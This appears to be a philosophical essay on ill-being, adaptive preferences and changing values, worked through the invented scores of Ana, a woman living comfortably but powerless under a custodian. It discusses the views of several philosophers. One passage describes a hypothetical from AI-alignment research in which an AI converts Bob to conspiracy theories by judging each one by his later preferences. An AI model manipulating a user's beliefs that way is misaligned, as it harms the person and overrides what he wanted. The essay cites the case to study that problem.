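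Kagan calls something a *robust bad* if it is bad in itself and not just worse than some alternative. A dreamless sleeper has no pleasure, but is not badly off in the way that someone with toothache is. Kelley, in *Subjective Theories of Ill-Being*, explains that a theory needs robust bads because a lack of good things can at worst leave a person at a neutral level, and it seems possible to be worse off than that.

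Kagan doubts that a frustrated desire is a robust bad. If he wants something and does not get it, he misses an improvement in his life. He would miss the same improvement if he got the thing but had never wanted it, and nobody would call that a misfortune. On this view, losing her work only deprives Ana of a good. *Objective List Theories and Ill-Being* (2019) defends a similar position for objective-list theories, on which certain supposed bads can block goods but have no negative weight of their own.

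Raibley's episode view, by contrast, counts *value frustration*, or failing at something one still values, as bad in itself. Heathwood (2022) supports this view with an argument in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*. A cloudy day is neutral for someone who does not care about the weather, but it seems worse than neutral for someone who wants sunshine, and anything worse than neutral must contain something bad. Heathwood adds that the question of ill-being also arises for theories about realising values.

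But Heathwood then doubts that the frustrated desire itself is bad, because people who want sunshine usually also dislike the clouds. On the *aversion view*, a thing is directly bad for someone only if they have a negative attitude towards it. To separate the two explanations, Heathwood imagines a train passenger who hears a rumour of free beer. The passenger would love one, but is not at all disappointed when the rumour proves false. At first it seems slightly worse to want the beer and not get it than never to have wanted it.

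Heathwood then considers the label in his shirt, which he dislikes feeling against his neck. When he can't feel it, he is no better off than he would be if he didn't mind it. If avoiding something one dislikes is not good in itself, not getting something one wants is probably not bad in itself either. He therefore tentatively sides with the aversion view. He also rejects treating both the frustrated desire and the aversion as bad, since that would count one misfortune twice.

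In *What Should the Desire Theorist Say About Ill-Being?*, Kelley reaches the same conclusion with the case of a man who has always wanted to be an architect but has no talent for it. His life seems tragic as long as we imagine that this upsets him. If he is completely at peace with it, Kelley thinks the man has missed a benefit but nothing bad has happened to him. Subjectivists hold that nothing can be good for people who are indifferent to it, and Kelley argues that they should say the same about what is bad.

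Kagan objects that a person can both want and dislike the same thing, which would then be good and bad for them at once. Ana might feel this way about no longer having to work, but she probably welcomes one feature of it, the free time, and hates another, being useless. Kagan allows that one thing can have a good feature and a bad one.

The two views differ less over values than over desires. Valuing something includes having feelings about it, so if Ana were wholly untroubled by losing her work, she would no longer fully value it. The views can still disagree about how bad a loss is. Suppose Ana thinks that governing the town matters as much as ever, but minds her exclusion a little less each year. On the frustration view, her loss remains about as bad as it was, while on the aversion view it becomes less bad.

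The aversion view also favours custody because free people get ill, worry about money and lose sleep, and they dislike all of it. Tiberius and DeYoung (2022), in *Pain, Depression, and Goal-Fulfillment Theories of Ill-Being*, use aversions to explain how a goal-based theory can count pain and nausea as bad. In Ana's first scores, her free life was ahead by 1.8 points. If such troubles lowered that life's score by more than this, and she came to terms with what custody took from her, custody would be the better life.

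### Ana's life rescored

Suppose that frustration is bad in itself, and that failing completely at a value is as bad as fulfilling it completely is good. Each value's score then ranges from minus its importance, if Ana does not fulfil it at all, to plus its importance, if she fulfils it completely. A value with importance *w* and fulfilment *f* scores *w*(2*f* − 1), so a half-fulfilled value scores zero. The table again assumes public powerlessness.

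| Value | Importance | Points when free | Points under custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Work on the town's water | 4 | 0.8 | −4.0 |
| A share in governing | 3 | 0 | −3.0 |
| Music | 3 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Comfort | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 17 | 2.8 | −0.8 |

The earlier method gave 9.9 for the free life and 8.1 for custody. Life in custody looked good on that method and now looks slightly bad, although nothing in it has changed. The new total is always twice the old one minus 17, the sum of the weights, so it ranks Ana's lives in the same order but moves the zero. A score of zero now means that she fulfils half of what she values, weighted by importance, rather than none of it. She fulfils 58 per cent when free and 48 per cent under custody, so the new zero happens to fall between the two lives.

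Both lives are good if we put the neutral point at 40 per cent, and both are bad if we put it at 60. There is little reason to put it at half except convenience. A woman who plays the piano half as well as she would like still gets something out of music. We cannot use Raibley's model of robust agency to locate the neutral point, because almost everyone resembles the model in some ways and differs from it in others.

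We can also count failure as bad and still get a positive total. If only complete failure takes points away, Ana keeps the 8.1 points she earned under custody and loses 7 for her work and her share in governing, which leaves 1.1. On the aversion view, if she still grieves for her work but is at peace about the council, she loses only 4 points, leaving 4.1.

The rescoring does have the advantage of distinguishing Ana from her sister Marta. They tied at 8.1 under custody, although Ana was failing at much more that she cared about. With failure counted as bad, Marta scores 5.2 and Ana −0.8. This seems closer to the truth, since they have the same comforts but only Ana has lost her life's work. The new method also gives much lower scores to the harsher kinds of custody, with −4.6 for a managed private life and −9.4 for futility.

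### The person who values nothing

If Ana stopped valuing anything, she would have nothing left to fail at, and she would score zero on either method. Her score would fall from 8.1 on the first method and rise from −0.8 on the second. It is hard to believe that valuing nothing would make her life slightly better, as the second method implies.

Deep depression can bring people close to this condition. *Desire Satisfaction Theories and the Problem of Depression* (2020) uses depression as an objection to the desire theory. People with clinical depression want almost nothing but get nearly all of what they do want, so the theory seems to imply that they are fairly well off.

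Tiberius holds that life goes badly for someone who, because of depression, finds no value in anything. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that her theory does not support this claim. Someone who cares about nothing does not mind caring about nothing. Such a person's life can't go well, since she has no values to fulfil, but nothing in her own point of view makes it go badly. The reviewer suggests that it may go badly because people have an emotional need to care about something. This is plausible, but it relies on human nature rather than on anything the person values.

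Aversions don't help here if the person has none left, and Tiberius and DeYoung treat this as a separate problem from pain. In *Well‑Being, Depression, and Desire*, Yu (2025) narrows the problem, arguing that it arises only in depression without any feeling at all, since people who feel wretched already have something bad in their lives. Even in people who feel nothing, the illness plausibly hides dispositions to act and feel without removing them, just as a glass wrapped in padding is still fragile. On this account, a depressed father who would delight in his daughter again if he recovered still wants to be with her, and the frustration of that desire is bad for him.

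Raibley and Tiberius's joint theory, as the University of Kansas reports it, counts wholehearted caring as a good in itself, so a person who values nothing lacks that good as well as value fulfilment. Their life is emptier but not below neutral. On Raibley's own model, a life can more easily fall below neutral, because a robust agent has a range of values and good psychological health, and a severely depressed person departs from that model whether or not they mind.

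Suppose the custodian keeps Ana comfortable, but custody gradually makes her stop caring. After some years she no longer thinks about the waterworks, practises the piano or looks forward to seeing her family. If she would start caring again as soon as someone gave her a pump to mend, then on Yu's account she still has her values and custody is still frustrating them. If nothing would revive her values, she has no frustrated values, and only the small pleasures of her day remain. On Raibley's theory, these pleasures do her a little good if she gets them through her own activity, just as buying and eating an apple would.

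Her life would then be slightly above neutral and far below the one she had, which is a believable judgement of a pleasant, empty life. It's much less believable that losing all her values would be a gain because it spared her some failures. Anyone who counts frustration as bad can avoid this result by also counting caring as good, as the joint theory does, but in Ana's case caring would have to be worth more than 0.8 points.

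### Custody compared with death

For someone already alive, the alternative to custody is an early death, not never having lived. Death would take away both the good and the bad in the remaining years. If we treat Ana's scores as yearly and assume she has thirty more years, by dying she would lose 243 points on the first method and avoid 24 negative points on the second. Small differences in what counts as bad therefore matter a great deal here.

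People who die lose the chance to realise values they would have developed later, as well as those they already hold. Raibley considers a version of his dissident in which the state executes her for her protest. He argues that the protest is probably not best for her, however much she wants reform, because what is best for her depends partly on what she would have come to value if she had lived, and on how far she would have realised it. The same reasoning applies to people with depression, which often lifts. Someone who cares about nothing this year may care about a great deal later, and would lose that by dying now.

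On Raibley's model, an early death is also bad in itself. Some of Ana's values can be fulfilled only while she is alive. If she died, her children would lose their mother, and she could no longer bring them up.

Bernard Williams approached the question through the desires that give people a reason to go on living. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), he imagined what would happen to these desires in an endless life. *Would Immortality Be Desirable* (2012) describes *categorical* desires as those people organise their lives around, such as wanting to write a novel or finish a research project. Other desires are *conditional* on being alive. Someone who expects to be alive tomorrow will want lunch, but lunch gives few people a reason to stay alive.

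The University of Notre Dame's *Is immortality desirable?* mentions Williams's example of a person who is deciding whether to go on living. If the person decides that something ahead is worth living for, their desire for it can't depend on assuming that they will be alive, because that is what they were deciding.

A custodian is very good at satisfying conditional desires. Ana wants to be warm and well fed for as long as she lives, but these comforts give her little reason to live longer. She does have reason to live longer to see her daughter grow up and to learn a sonata she has always meant to learn. Williams also held that a future worth surviving for must let people satisfy the aims that made them want to survive. Custody meets this condition for Ana's family and her music, but not for her aim of keeping the town's water safe.

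Someone less fortunate, such as a surgeon who lived only to save patients, might have nothing left but conditional desires. According to Pomona College's notes on Williams, people in that position have no strong reason to prefer continued life to death. This alone does not give them a reason to prefer death. However, Williams did think death would be preferable to an endless life. Hauskeller (2021) explains in *When Death Comes Too Late* that Williams thought anyone who lived long enough would become indifferent to the world and to themselves, and that it would be better to die before that happened. Hauskeller notes that most critics have rejected the argument.

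Even if Williams is right about endless lives, custody need not last long enough to exhaust anyone's interests. His distinction is also less sharp than it looks. A widower who looks forward each evening to the next morning's coffee and a walk round the garden has no great project, but he still seems to have something to live for.

To rank custody below death for a particular person, we would need four assumptions:

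1. Failing at a value, or minding the failure, is bad in itself.
2. These bads outweigh all the good that remains, including family, friendship, health and pleasure.
3. The balance stays negative over the rest of the person's life, so that they neither recover what they lost nor come to care about anything they can still achieve.
4. Dying early adds no comparable loss of its own.

Failure can plausibly be bad in itself, but it is much harder to believe that it would outweigh everything else for someone like Ana, who has a family she loves and more time for music. Her score of −0.8 also depends on an arbitrary choice of neutral point. A negative balance would have to last for decades, although people often find new things to care about. On Raibley's model, an early death is a further loss.

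A life of futility comes closest to meeting all four conditions. Suppose a man fails at everything he tries, can't stop caring about it, and has nobody to love. He might lose little that was good by dying. But caring includes feeling, so he would probably also be miserable, and his life would then no longer be an example of a comfortable life without power.

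## Judging a change of values: by the old ones, the new ones or the whole life

Ana's losses under custody depend on her continuing to care about her work and her share in governing, and she might do better to care about something else. Tiberius holds that living well sometimes requires people to change what they value. Jane, the novelist without talent, might do better with another outlet for her creativity, for example. But Tiberius notes in *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help* that if Jane will never give up her dream, a friend's long effort to talk her out of it may do no good.

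The advice given to Jane may not suit Ana, even though custody has made Ana's work as hopeless as Jane's novels. Jane would keep her basic values, creativity and accomplishment, and change only how she pursues them. If Ana cares specifically about keeping her neighbours safe, no other activity will do, and she would have to stop caring about that and start caring about something else. The two women also fail for different reasons, since Jane lacks talent while the custodian took Ana's work away. Values that people form because better options were closed raise further doubts, but we can assume for now that Ana's new values are free of them.

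### Ana's new scores

After some years without public power, Ana stops caring about the waterworks and the council. She takes up gardening (importance 3, fulfilment 0.8) and chess (importance 2, fulfilment 0.7). Gardening adds 2.4 points and chess 1.4, so her total rises from 8.1 to 11.9. Her free life scored 9.9, so she now seems better off than if the custodian had never come.

The table compares this life with some alternatives. The third column gives her points as a share of the most she could have, given what she values. In the last column, failure counts as bad in itself.

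| Ana's life | Total | Share of what she values | Total if failure is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, with her old values | 9.9 | 58% | 2.8 |
| Custody, with her old values | 8.1 | 48% | −0.8 |
| Custody, with gardening and chess added to her old values | 11.9 | 54% | 1.8 |
| Custody, with gardening and chess in place of work and governing | 11.9 | 79% | 8.8 |
| Custody, with work and governing dropped and nothing new | 8.1 | 81% | 6.2 |

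On the simple total, Ana gains nothing by letting go of her old values. They earned no points under custody, so she would also reach 11.9 if she took up both hobbies and went on grieving for her work. The gain comes entirely from the hobbies, and she could have had some of it without custody. If she had taken them up while free and done half as well at them because she had less time, her free life would have scored 11.8. A simple total also implies that people can keep improving their lives by taking up more hobbies.

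Averaging avoids that result, because a new value raises the average only if the person fulfils it better than the rest. But averaging can also give people a higher score for caring about less. Ana does best if she drops work and governing from her values and adds nothing in their place, since someone who cared only about comfort would score 100 per cent.

We could instead count new values for less until they are well established. *Well-being and the problem of unstable desires* makes a similar proposal for desire theories, that how much a desire's fulfilment matters depends on both the desire's average strength and how long the person has held it. If Ana's hobbies counted for 40 per cent of their stated importance, her total would be 9.6, slightly below that of the free life. The two lives would be equal at about 47 per cent. Such a discount fits the thought that a pastime taken up last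 spring can't replace twenty years' work. However, a mother may love her week-old baby more than anything she has ever cared about, so time is a poor measure of how deeply someone values something. The discount would also shrink as Ana went on gardening, so it would only delay her recovery.

### By the old values

These scores are based on the values Ana has while living each life. We could instead judge the change by the values she had before it. When Ana was an engineer running the waterworks, she cared nothing for gardening or chess, so by those values her new life is worth 8.1, the same as custody without the hobbies. The change doesn't make her any worse off, because custody had already reduced her work and governing to zero. But custody is still a loss by her earlier values, however much she enjoys gardening.

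This standard makes nearly every change of values look like a mistake. *The Desire Machine*, a paper on whether people should change their desires to fit the world, explains that people tend to bring about what they want, so anyone who stops wanting a thing becomes less likely to get it. By the old desires, that is a reason not to lose any of them. Growing up would be a disaster by this standard, since few adults still pursue what they wanted at five.

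The error is easy to see with simple tastes. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, recalls a brother who loathed broccoli and saw no point in learning to like it, because he would then end up eating it. This is funny because he already wanted to enjoy his food, and broccoli would have become one more thing to enjoy. Ana's case is harder because it is difficult to name one thing that she wanted from the waterworks and now gets from her garden, unless it is success at whatever she cares about.

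Holding to old values can also make people miserable. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which of a person's preferences an AI should serve if those preferences change. In a case they adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate the life once he has it. An assistant that served only his original preferences would push him to become a poet and to remain one.

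### By the new values

If we judge by the new values instead, Ana's life under custody scores 11.9 and her old free life, without gardening or chess, scores 6.0. She may well say she is glad she changed.

Pettigrew argues that this is the wrong comparison, and that we should ask how good each life would be by the values Ana would have in that life, which means comparing 11.9 with 9.9. In one example, you choose between two menus. The first gives you a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, then serves you the sorbet. The second gives you a pill that makes you hate both, the sorbet slightly more, then serves you the chocolate. You will prefer chocolate either way, but the first menu is obviously better because you will love what you eat.

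According to *The Desire Machine*, Krister Bykvist endorsed a similar principle in "Prudence for Changing Selves" (2006). On this principle, if one of your possible future selves would want its own life more than another would want its own, the first self's life is better for you. McKerlie (2007), in *Comments on Krister Bykvist ‘Prudence for Changing Selves’*, accepts Bykvist's solution in its broadest form.

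Bykvist describes someone who will prefer being single if they marry and prefer being married if they stay single. Either choice will leave them preferring the other, but we can still ask which self would want its life more. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist warns of a deeper problem for anyone who ranks a person's possible lives by her preferences but judges whether each life is good by her desires. A woman might prefer marriage whether or not she is married, yet hate her life as a wife and love it as a single woman. On that view, married life would be better for her than single life, even though married life would be bad for her and single life would be good.

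Judging by the new values also favours whichever values are easiest to satisfy. *The Desire Machine* compares a desire to go to Mars with a desire to take up woodworking. If someone could acquire either, woodworking seems the better choice, because they are far more likely to succeed at it. By the same reasoning, the best desires to acquire are for things that have already happened.

Dorsey (2019), in *Preferences and Prudential Reasons*, describes the resulting puzzle. If satisfying our preferences is good for us, self-interest seems to give us no more reason to pursue what we want than to make ourselves want what we already have. Dorsey thinks a preference-based theory can avoid this result. Heathwood discusses Dorsey's example of Faith, who has the skill and training to become an astronaut. She can take the last tests, or take a pill that will permanently make her prefer to be a highly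 regarded Air Force pilot. Dorsey expects people to find taking the pill imprudent.

Many people will agree, but Faith can still become an astronaut. If she had failed the tests and could never take them again, the pill would look much more sensible. Ana is in that position once custody is permanent. So Faith's case is a reason not to choose custody expecting to get used to it, but it gives someone already living under it little reason not to adapt.

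### Over the whole life

A judgement of the whole life has to count both sets of values. The simplest way is to score each year by the values Ana holds in that year. If she spends ten years missing her work at 8.1 a year and twenty years gardening at 11.9 a year, her total is 319, compared with 297 for thirty free years. Custody scores higher than freedom if her values change within about 15.8 years.

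In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want to see. He would rate the first at −100, but it would turn him into a believer, who would rate each later one at +100. His total would be positive from the third theory on, so an AI that used this method, rating each theory by his preferences when he sees it, would convert him.

Pettigrew objects that the method puts too much emphasis on satisfying people's preferences at each moment. For example, Chinara is thinking of writing a novel. While writing it, she will care intensely about having written a book and very little about the process, but she will lose interest once it is finished. At no moment will she have what she then wants, yet writing the novel would surely not be irrational. Tiberius could agree, since working effectively towards something one values may itself be part of a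 fulfilling life. Pettigrew also objects that the method pays too little attention to what people value now, because it implies that they should change their values whenever they would then get more of what they valued.

Pettigrew proposes treating a person as something like a company made up of past, present and future selves. The present self is the chief executive and decides for them all by taking a weighted average of how much each would value the outcome. Aneri, for example, must choose between becoming a conservation officer and joining the police. She now values life as a conservation officer at 6 and life in the police at 2, but police training would lead her to value life in the police at 18. She should join the police if her future self receives more than a quarter of the weight.

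In Ana's case, the method compares a free life that she would rate at 9.9 throughout with a life under custody that she rates at 8.1 before the change and 11.9 after it. Custody is better if the later Ana's ratings get more than about 47 per cent of the weight. The calculation works only if we can measure how much the engineer and the gardener care on the same scale, which is doubtful, and the result also depends on the weights.

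Giving equal weight to a person's past, present and future selves can lead to terrible choices. Suppose a woman rates life in her oppressive society at 4. She could campaign for and achieve a society she would rate at 6, or learn to approve of the oppression and then rate her current society at 12. With equal weights, learning to approve averages 6.7 and campaigning averages 6. Pettigrew calls this the Stoic objection: by this method, people should join their oppressors even when they could beat them.

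Pettigrew gives more weight to selves whose values are closer to one's present values, and some weight to past selves who made sacrifices. Blandine spent years practising music but also worked hard at school in case music never paid. She then lost interest in music, and her schoolwork won her a place to study physics. If a friend now asks her to join a band, Pettigrew thinks it reasonable for her to give some weight to what her past self wanted. Ana likewise owes much of what she has to the years she gave to the waterworks.

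These weights make sense for someone deciding what to do, but they are less suitable for measuring wellbeing. The engineer's values are closest to Ana's own before the change, and the gardener's are closest afterwards. The same life would therefore be bad for her when she judged it at forty and good at sixty. A theory of how well her life goes needs weights that don't depend on when she judges it. The obvious choice is to count every year equally, which brings back the Stoic objection.

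Asking what Ana wants to value may not settle the matter. Voorhoeve argues that people have a central interest in having the preferences they want to have, but recognises that these higher preferences can change too, which makes them hard to use as a measure. Pettigrew's Giang, who values only seriousness, would like to care a little more about fun, and that seems a good reason for him to spend time with a friend who cares about it. But Pettigrew adds that when people's values conflict with what they would like to value, nothing guarantees that the values are what should change.

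Carroll and colleagues consider a stricter test that avoids having to choose. An AI may influence people only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences they could come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. Ana's new hobbies pass if the alternative is custody without them, because she is no worse off by her old values as an engineer and better off by her new values as a gardener. They fail if the alternative is a free life, which is still better by her old values.

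### The desire machine

*The Desire Machine* takes judging by new desires to its limit. It describes an imaginary device that alters people's brains so that they want everything that actually happens. They return to the same world and are delighted with all of it. But because they never want anything to be different, they lose any motive to act and sink into lethargy. Nozick's experience machine gives people pleasure without really giving them what they want, but the desire machine gives them both, so hedonists and desire theorists seem bound to recommend it. The paper considers it clear that entering would not be good for anyone.

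Desire theorists might reply that a change must make a person's desires more coherent. For example, people should not want both a thing and its opposite, or something they know to be impossible, and they should want the means to their ends. On this view, it is rational to revise one's desires step by step so that they fit together better, but suddenly wanting everything is not a revision of this kind.

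The paper gives three objections:

- People adjust their beliefs to what they observe as well as to one another, but it is unclear what could play the part of observation for desires. Dorsey has suggested people's judgements of lives they have actually lived. However, each person has lived only one life, and someone who had been through the machine would judge theirs to be excellent.
- Coherence is the wrong standard for ordinary changes. An adult's desires are not a more coherent version of a five-year-old's, yet nothing has gone wrong. Meanwhile, a person with no desires is perfectly coherent, and Stalin's wish to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with his other wishes.
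- Even if coherence explained why people should not enter the machine, it would not make those who had entered any worse off. They would still have more of what they want than anyone else.

The last objection matters most for Ana. An engineer's sudden passion for chess may not follow from anything she cared about before, but that is no reason to think her life goes badly once she has it.

The paper's own solution is that desires can be right or wrong about their objects, as fears and beliefs can. A desire is fitting if its object is desirable, just as fear is fitting if its object is dangerous. The more fitting a desire is, the more good it does a person to satisfy it. People who have used the machine want every injustice in the world, and these desires are so unfitting that satisfying them adds little or nothing. What is fitting can vary with the individual. Dog food, for example, is desirable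 for a dog but not for its owner. But what is fitting doesn't depend only on what the individual wants, so the paper accepts that its view is no longer pure subjectivism.

This deals with the machine but gives little reason to object to Ana's new life, because gardening and chess are good things to want. To show that the change made her worse off, a critic would have to claim that safe water is more fitting to care about than roses. Many people would agree, though they may be thinking of how admirable her work was rather than how much it benefited her. The solution also implies that the grass-counter gains less from his hobby than a botanist gains from hers, even if he loves it just as much. Subjectivists adopted their view largely to avoid such judgements.

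### What Tiberius and Raibley can reply

Tiberius and Raibley can reject the desire machine without any standard of fittingness, because it leaves people with desires but hardly any values. On Monday, a father who has used it wants his daughter to be well because she is well, and on Tuesday he wants her to be ill because she has caught a fever. If he valued her health, he would want it on both days and make plans to protect it. On Raibley's theory, the father also realises no values, because he no longer does anything.

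A more limited device would be harder to reject. Suppose it replaced Ana's attachment to the waterworks overnight with a lasting love of gardening. She would plan, work and succeed like any other gardener.

Raibley points out that people can't easily change what they really care about. Tiberius agrees, and thinks that they need a reasonable prospect of benefit before they will make the effort. This explains why few people could adapt to custody just by deciding to. However, the difficulty depends on what human beings are like now. If the custodian had a drug that changed people's values, the difficulty would disappear, and neither philosopher thinks that a value is better for being hard to acquire.

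The demand that values suit a person's emotions sets a deeper limit on how far people can adapt. Someone who needs to be needed can't simply switch to chess. Ana might resolve to love gardening and find that it bores her, or that she still longs to be useful. Either way, her new value would not be fully appropriate on Tiberius's theory, and on Raibley's the conflict would be bad for her in itself. But Raibley's reason for adjusting conscious values to feelings and drives is that these are hard to change. If a device could alter Ana's temperament too, his theory would not settle whether her values or her temperament should change.

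Raibley also requires values to respond to experience. Ana meets this requirement if she tries gardening for several summers, finds that she enjoys it, and gradually lets the council go because she sees she will never return to it. A love of gardening that appeared overnight would not meet it. But this is only one feature of his model, and the altered Ana could match it well in other respects. She might later test her new love against experience and keep it.

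He has a better answer to the case of someone who adapts by giving things up. A robust agent has a wide range of values, so Ana does not do best by dropping her work and taking up nothing, although averaging implied that she would. Both theories give good reasons against wanting whatever happens or wanting hardly anything, but much less reason to object to a slow change from one absorbing activity to another.

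### When a change costs nothing

For someone already under permanent custody, a change like Ana's costs little and may gain a great deal. It is a stricter requirement that she end up no worse off than if she had stayed free. For that, all of these conditions would have to hold:

1. Her new values suit her emotions, and she endorses them even when she thinks clearly about what she gave up.
2. She came to them through experience.
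3. She cares about them as deeply as she cared about her work, and has really stopped missing it.
4. She fulfils them through her own activity.
5. Her whole life, including the years of adjustment, contains at least as much fulfilment as the best life she could have had in freedom.

Ana could meet the first four under public powerlessness. The last is much harder to meet, because a free Ana could also have taken up new interests. When she pursued both hobbies half as well, her free life scored 11.8 a year, or 354 over thirty years. Ten years of missing her work followed by twenty of gardening score 319. On these invented figures, she would have to complete the change in under ten months to lose nothing.

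In a managed private life, she could meet the conditions only if the options included something she could love. Under futility she could not meet the fourth condition, because her roses would grow just as well without her. If gardening and chess then scored 0.1, as music did, her total would be only 4.3, however sincerely she had changed. People who grow up under the mildest kind of custody could meet the conditions most easily, because they would have no earlier work to miss and no years of adjustment.

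## Values formed under constraint or shaped by the one in control

So far we have assumed that Ana came to love gardening and chess through her own experience. But people often stop wanting things because they can't have them, and a custodian could cause this on purpose. Some philosophers think that fulfilling a value formed in this way does a person less good, or none.

### Sour grapes and the contented slave

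In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), uses this fable to criticise utilitarians who want society to satisfy people's preferences. By their standard, the fox loses nothing if others keep the grapes from him, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he can't get them. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. *Adaptive values* are likewise values that a person has formed or lowered because better options were unavailable.

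Elster distinguishes the fox from a Buddhist who trains himself to want less. The Buddhist chooses to change and knows why, whereas the fox's change comes from a drive that works "behind his back". A preference learned from experience also differs from the fox's. A woman who has lived in both the city and the country and prefers the country will probably stay there even if a city flat falls vacant. Someone who scorned the city only because she couldn't afford it may change her mind as soon as she can.

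We could test Ana in the same way by imagining that the custodian reopened the council. If she left her garden to take back her seat, her indifference was probably sour grapes. If she went back to her roses after one meeting, she had probably learned to prefer gardening.

Elster has two objections to satisfying adaptive preferences. If people could adapt to anything, whatever anyone did would satisfy them, so aiming to satisfy them would give no guidance. It also seems wrong to justify a deprivation by citing preferences that it produced.

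The standard human case is the contented slave, a man born into slavery who wants only what his master allows, gets most of it and calls his life good. If wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, he seems to be doing well. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum uses real cases of deprivation to argue against relying on people's existing preferences. Nussbaum (2001) concludes in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* that some of these preferences are a bad basis for social policy.

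One of Nussbaum's cases is Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. According to Nussbaum, Vasanti seems to have thought at the time that abuse was painful and bad, but something women had to put up with. She had no idea that it violated her rights. She later left her husband and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police.

Vasanti's story is a strong argument against basing policy on existing preferences, but a weaker one against subjectivism about wellbeing. She already thought the abuse was bad, so a subjectivist can say that her life went badly because she suffered something she hated. She put up with it because she saw no better option, and many people who seem to have adapted to hardship would choose something better if they could. In *Adaptive Preferences*, Khader discusses the claim that apparent adaptation may be a self-interested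 response to bad conditions, or may reflect a different culture's idea of a good life. She argues that a theory of adaptive preferences must take seriously the risk of mistaking either of these for adaptation.

Many people outside philosophy seem to share this caution. *Adaptive Preferences: An Empirical Investigation of Feminist Perspectives* reports a survey in which participants often judged that a woman's acceptance of domestic violence could be rational and free, and could reflect who she was. The harder case for subjectivists is a slave who would turn down freedom even if he knew exactly what it was like.

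### Should satisfaction have to be autonomous?

L. W. Sumner offers a subjectivist answer in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996). He identifies wellbeing with being happy with one's life, provided that the happiness is informed and autonomous. It is informed if learning the relevant facts would not undermine it. It is autonomous if people judge their lives by standards that are really their own, and not the product of manipulation or of an upbringing that left them unable to question those standards. The slave's contentment is probably not autonomous, so we need not accept it as the measure of his wellbeing.

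It is hard to say which influences stop a person's standards from being their own. All children get many of their values from adults, and Tiberius notes in *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help* that people think raising children well includes giving them the right desires. Influence alone therefore can't distinguish how parents shape their children's values from how masters shape their slaves' values. Sumner answers that a good upbringing leaves people able to criticise what they learned, but this ability comes in degrees, and few people ever examine all their standards.

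It is also unclear how to treat attitudes that fail the test. Ignoring them seems wrong, because if the slave loves singing with his friends in the evening, a master who forbids it surely harms him, however the slave came to love it. Replacing his attitudes with those he would have if he were autonomous also seems wrong. Perhaps he would then love law, but giving him law books now would do him little good.

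Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that subjectivists should not use autonomy, or any other ideal condition, to erase or replace adaptive attitudes. He also argues that the most natural form of subjectivism without such a condition can explain why the wellbeing of people with adaptive attitudes should not be restricted to fulfilling those attitudes. If he is right, adaptive preferences count against idealisation, although many subjectivists have taken them as a reason for it.

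We can see how this might work by comparing the slave's actual life with one in which someone frees him. In his actual life, singing is good for him because he loves it. If he were free, he might also come to love a trade, a house of his own and travel. Those things would then be good for him for the same reason, whether or not he secretly wants them now. So his small pleasures are real goods, but he is missing much larger ones.

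### Is adaptation itself the problem?

Donald Bruckner, in "In Defense of Adaptive Preferences" (2009), argues that many preferences that philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are rational and worth pursuing. He tells the good ones from the bad by how the person who holds them appraises them. Suppose a young footballer gives up hope of a professional career because no club wants him, and comes to love coaching. If he thinks it over and is glad of the change, there is nothing wrong with his new preference, even though he formed it because he couldn't have his first choice. This test resembles Tiberius's requirement that people endorse their values on reflection. Its weakness is that a slave who has fully adapted to slavery might also approve of his own preferences.

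Dorsey (2018) goes further in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*. He argues that if the usual examples are problematic, it can't be because they are adaptive, though he takes no position on whether they are problematic. One can support this by imagining two servants equally devoted to the same harsh master. The first had no other choice and adapted. The second could have left at any time, but has always had an unusual taste for obedience. If the first man's devotion seems a poor basis for his wellbeing, so does the second man's. The footballer, by contrast, has adapted without apparent harm.

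If Dorsey is right, Ana's love of gardening doesn't count for less just because she took it up after losing her work. A critic would need some other objection, for example that she secretly dislikes gardening, that she believes something false about the council, or that gardening is not worth caring about. A subjectivist can make the first two objections but not the third.

Elizabeth Barnes (2009) raises a related worry in "Disability and Adaptive Preference". Many disabled people say that their lives go well and that they would not want to be non-disabled. Outsiders who already believe that disability is bad may explain this away as adaptation, and Barnes objects that talk of adaptive preferences can then entrench their prejudice. The outsiders need an independent reason to think the preference is mistaken.

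The same caution applies to custody. If we dismissed every contented person in custody as having merely adapted to it, we could never discover that custody suited anyone. But if we accepted every report of contentment, we might miss mistreatment. It would be better to ask whether people would still be content if they knew how their contentment came about, and whether they would take other options if they had them.

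The answer might also depend on when we ask. In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, Terlazzo (2018) argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from one point in time and bad from another. Her argument relies on transformative experiences, which change what people care about. While she is an engineer, Ana might have good reason to dread losing her concern for the water supply, but once she is a gardener she might have no reason to regret having lost it. This leaves us without a single verdict on Ana's life as a whole, as do the competing ways of judging a change of values.

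### The slave on Tiberius's theory

The three conditions for appropriate values rule out most of what a real slave might seem to value. If a slave says he values serving his master but feels fear and exhaustion whenever he does it, the value does not suit his emotions. If he values serving his master and keeping his children near him, he can't rely on fulfilling both, because the master may sell the children. A value-fulfilment theorist can therefore say that he is doing badly without needing a separate rule against adaptive values.

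A slave whose few values suit him and fit together would meet all three conditions. Whether his life is still much less good than it could have been depends on which lives we count as available to him. If we treat slavery as a fixed part of his environment, he may already have nearly the best life available. That answer is useful to a friend who wants to help him but can't free him. But to assess what slavery does to him, it makes more sense to include the lives he could have if others freed him.

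In "Adaptive Values and Subjective Ill-Being", a chapter in a 2025 collection on ill-being, Tiberius and Qiannan Li connect adaptive values, as the title indicates, with what a subjectivist can count as bad for a person. The contented slave is hardest for a subjectivist to account for on this point. If he neither fails at anything he values nor dislikes anything in his life, he has neither of the two things that subjectivists usually treat as bad in themselves, so a subjectivist can say that he is missing a great deal but not that his life is bad.

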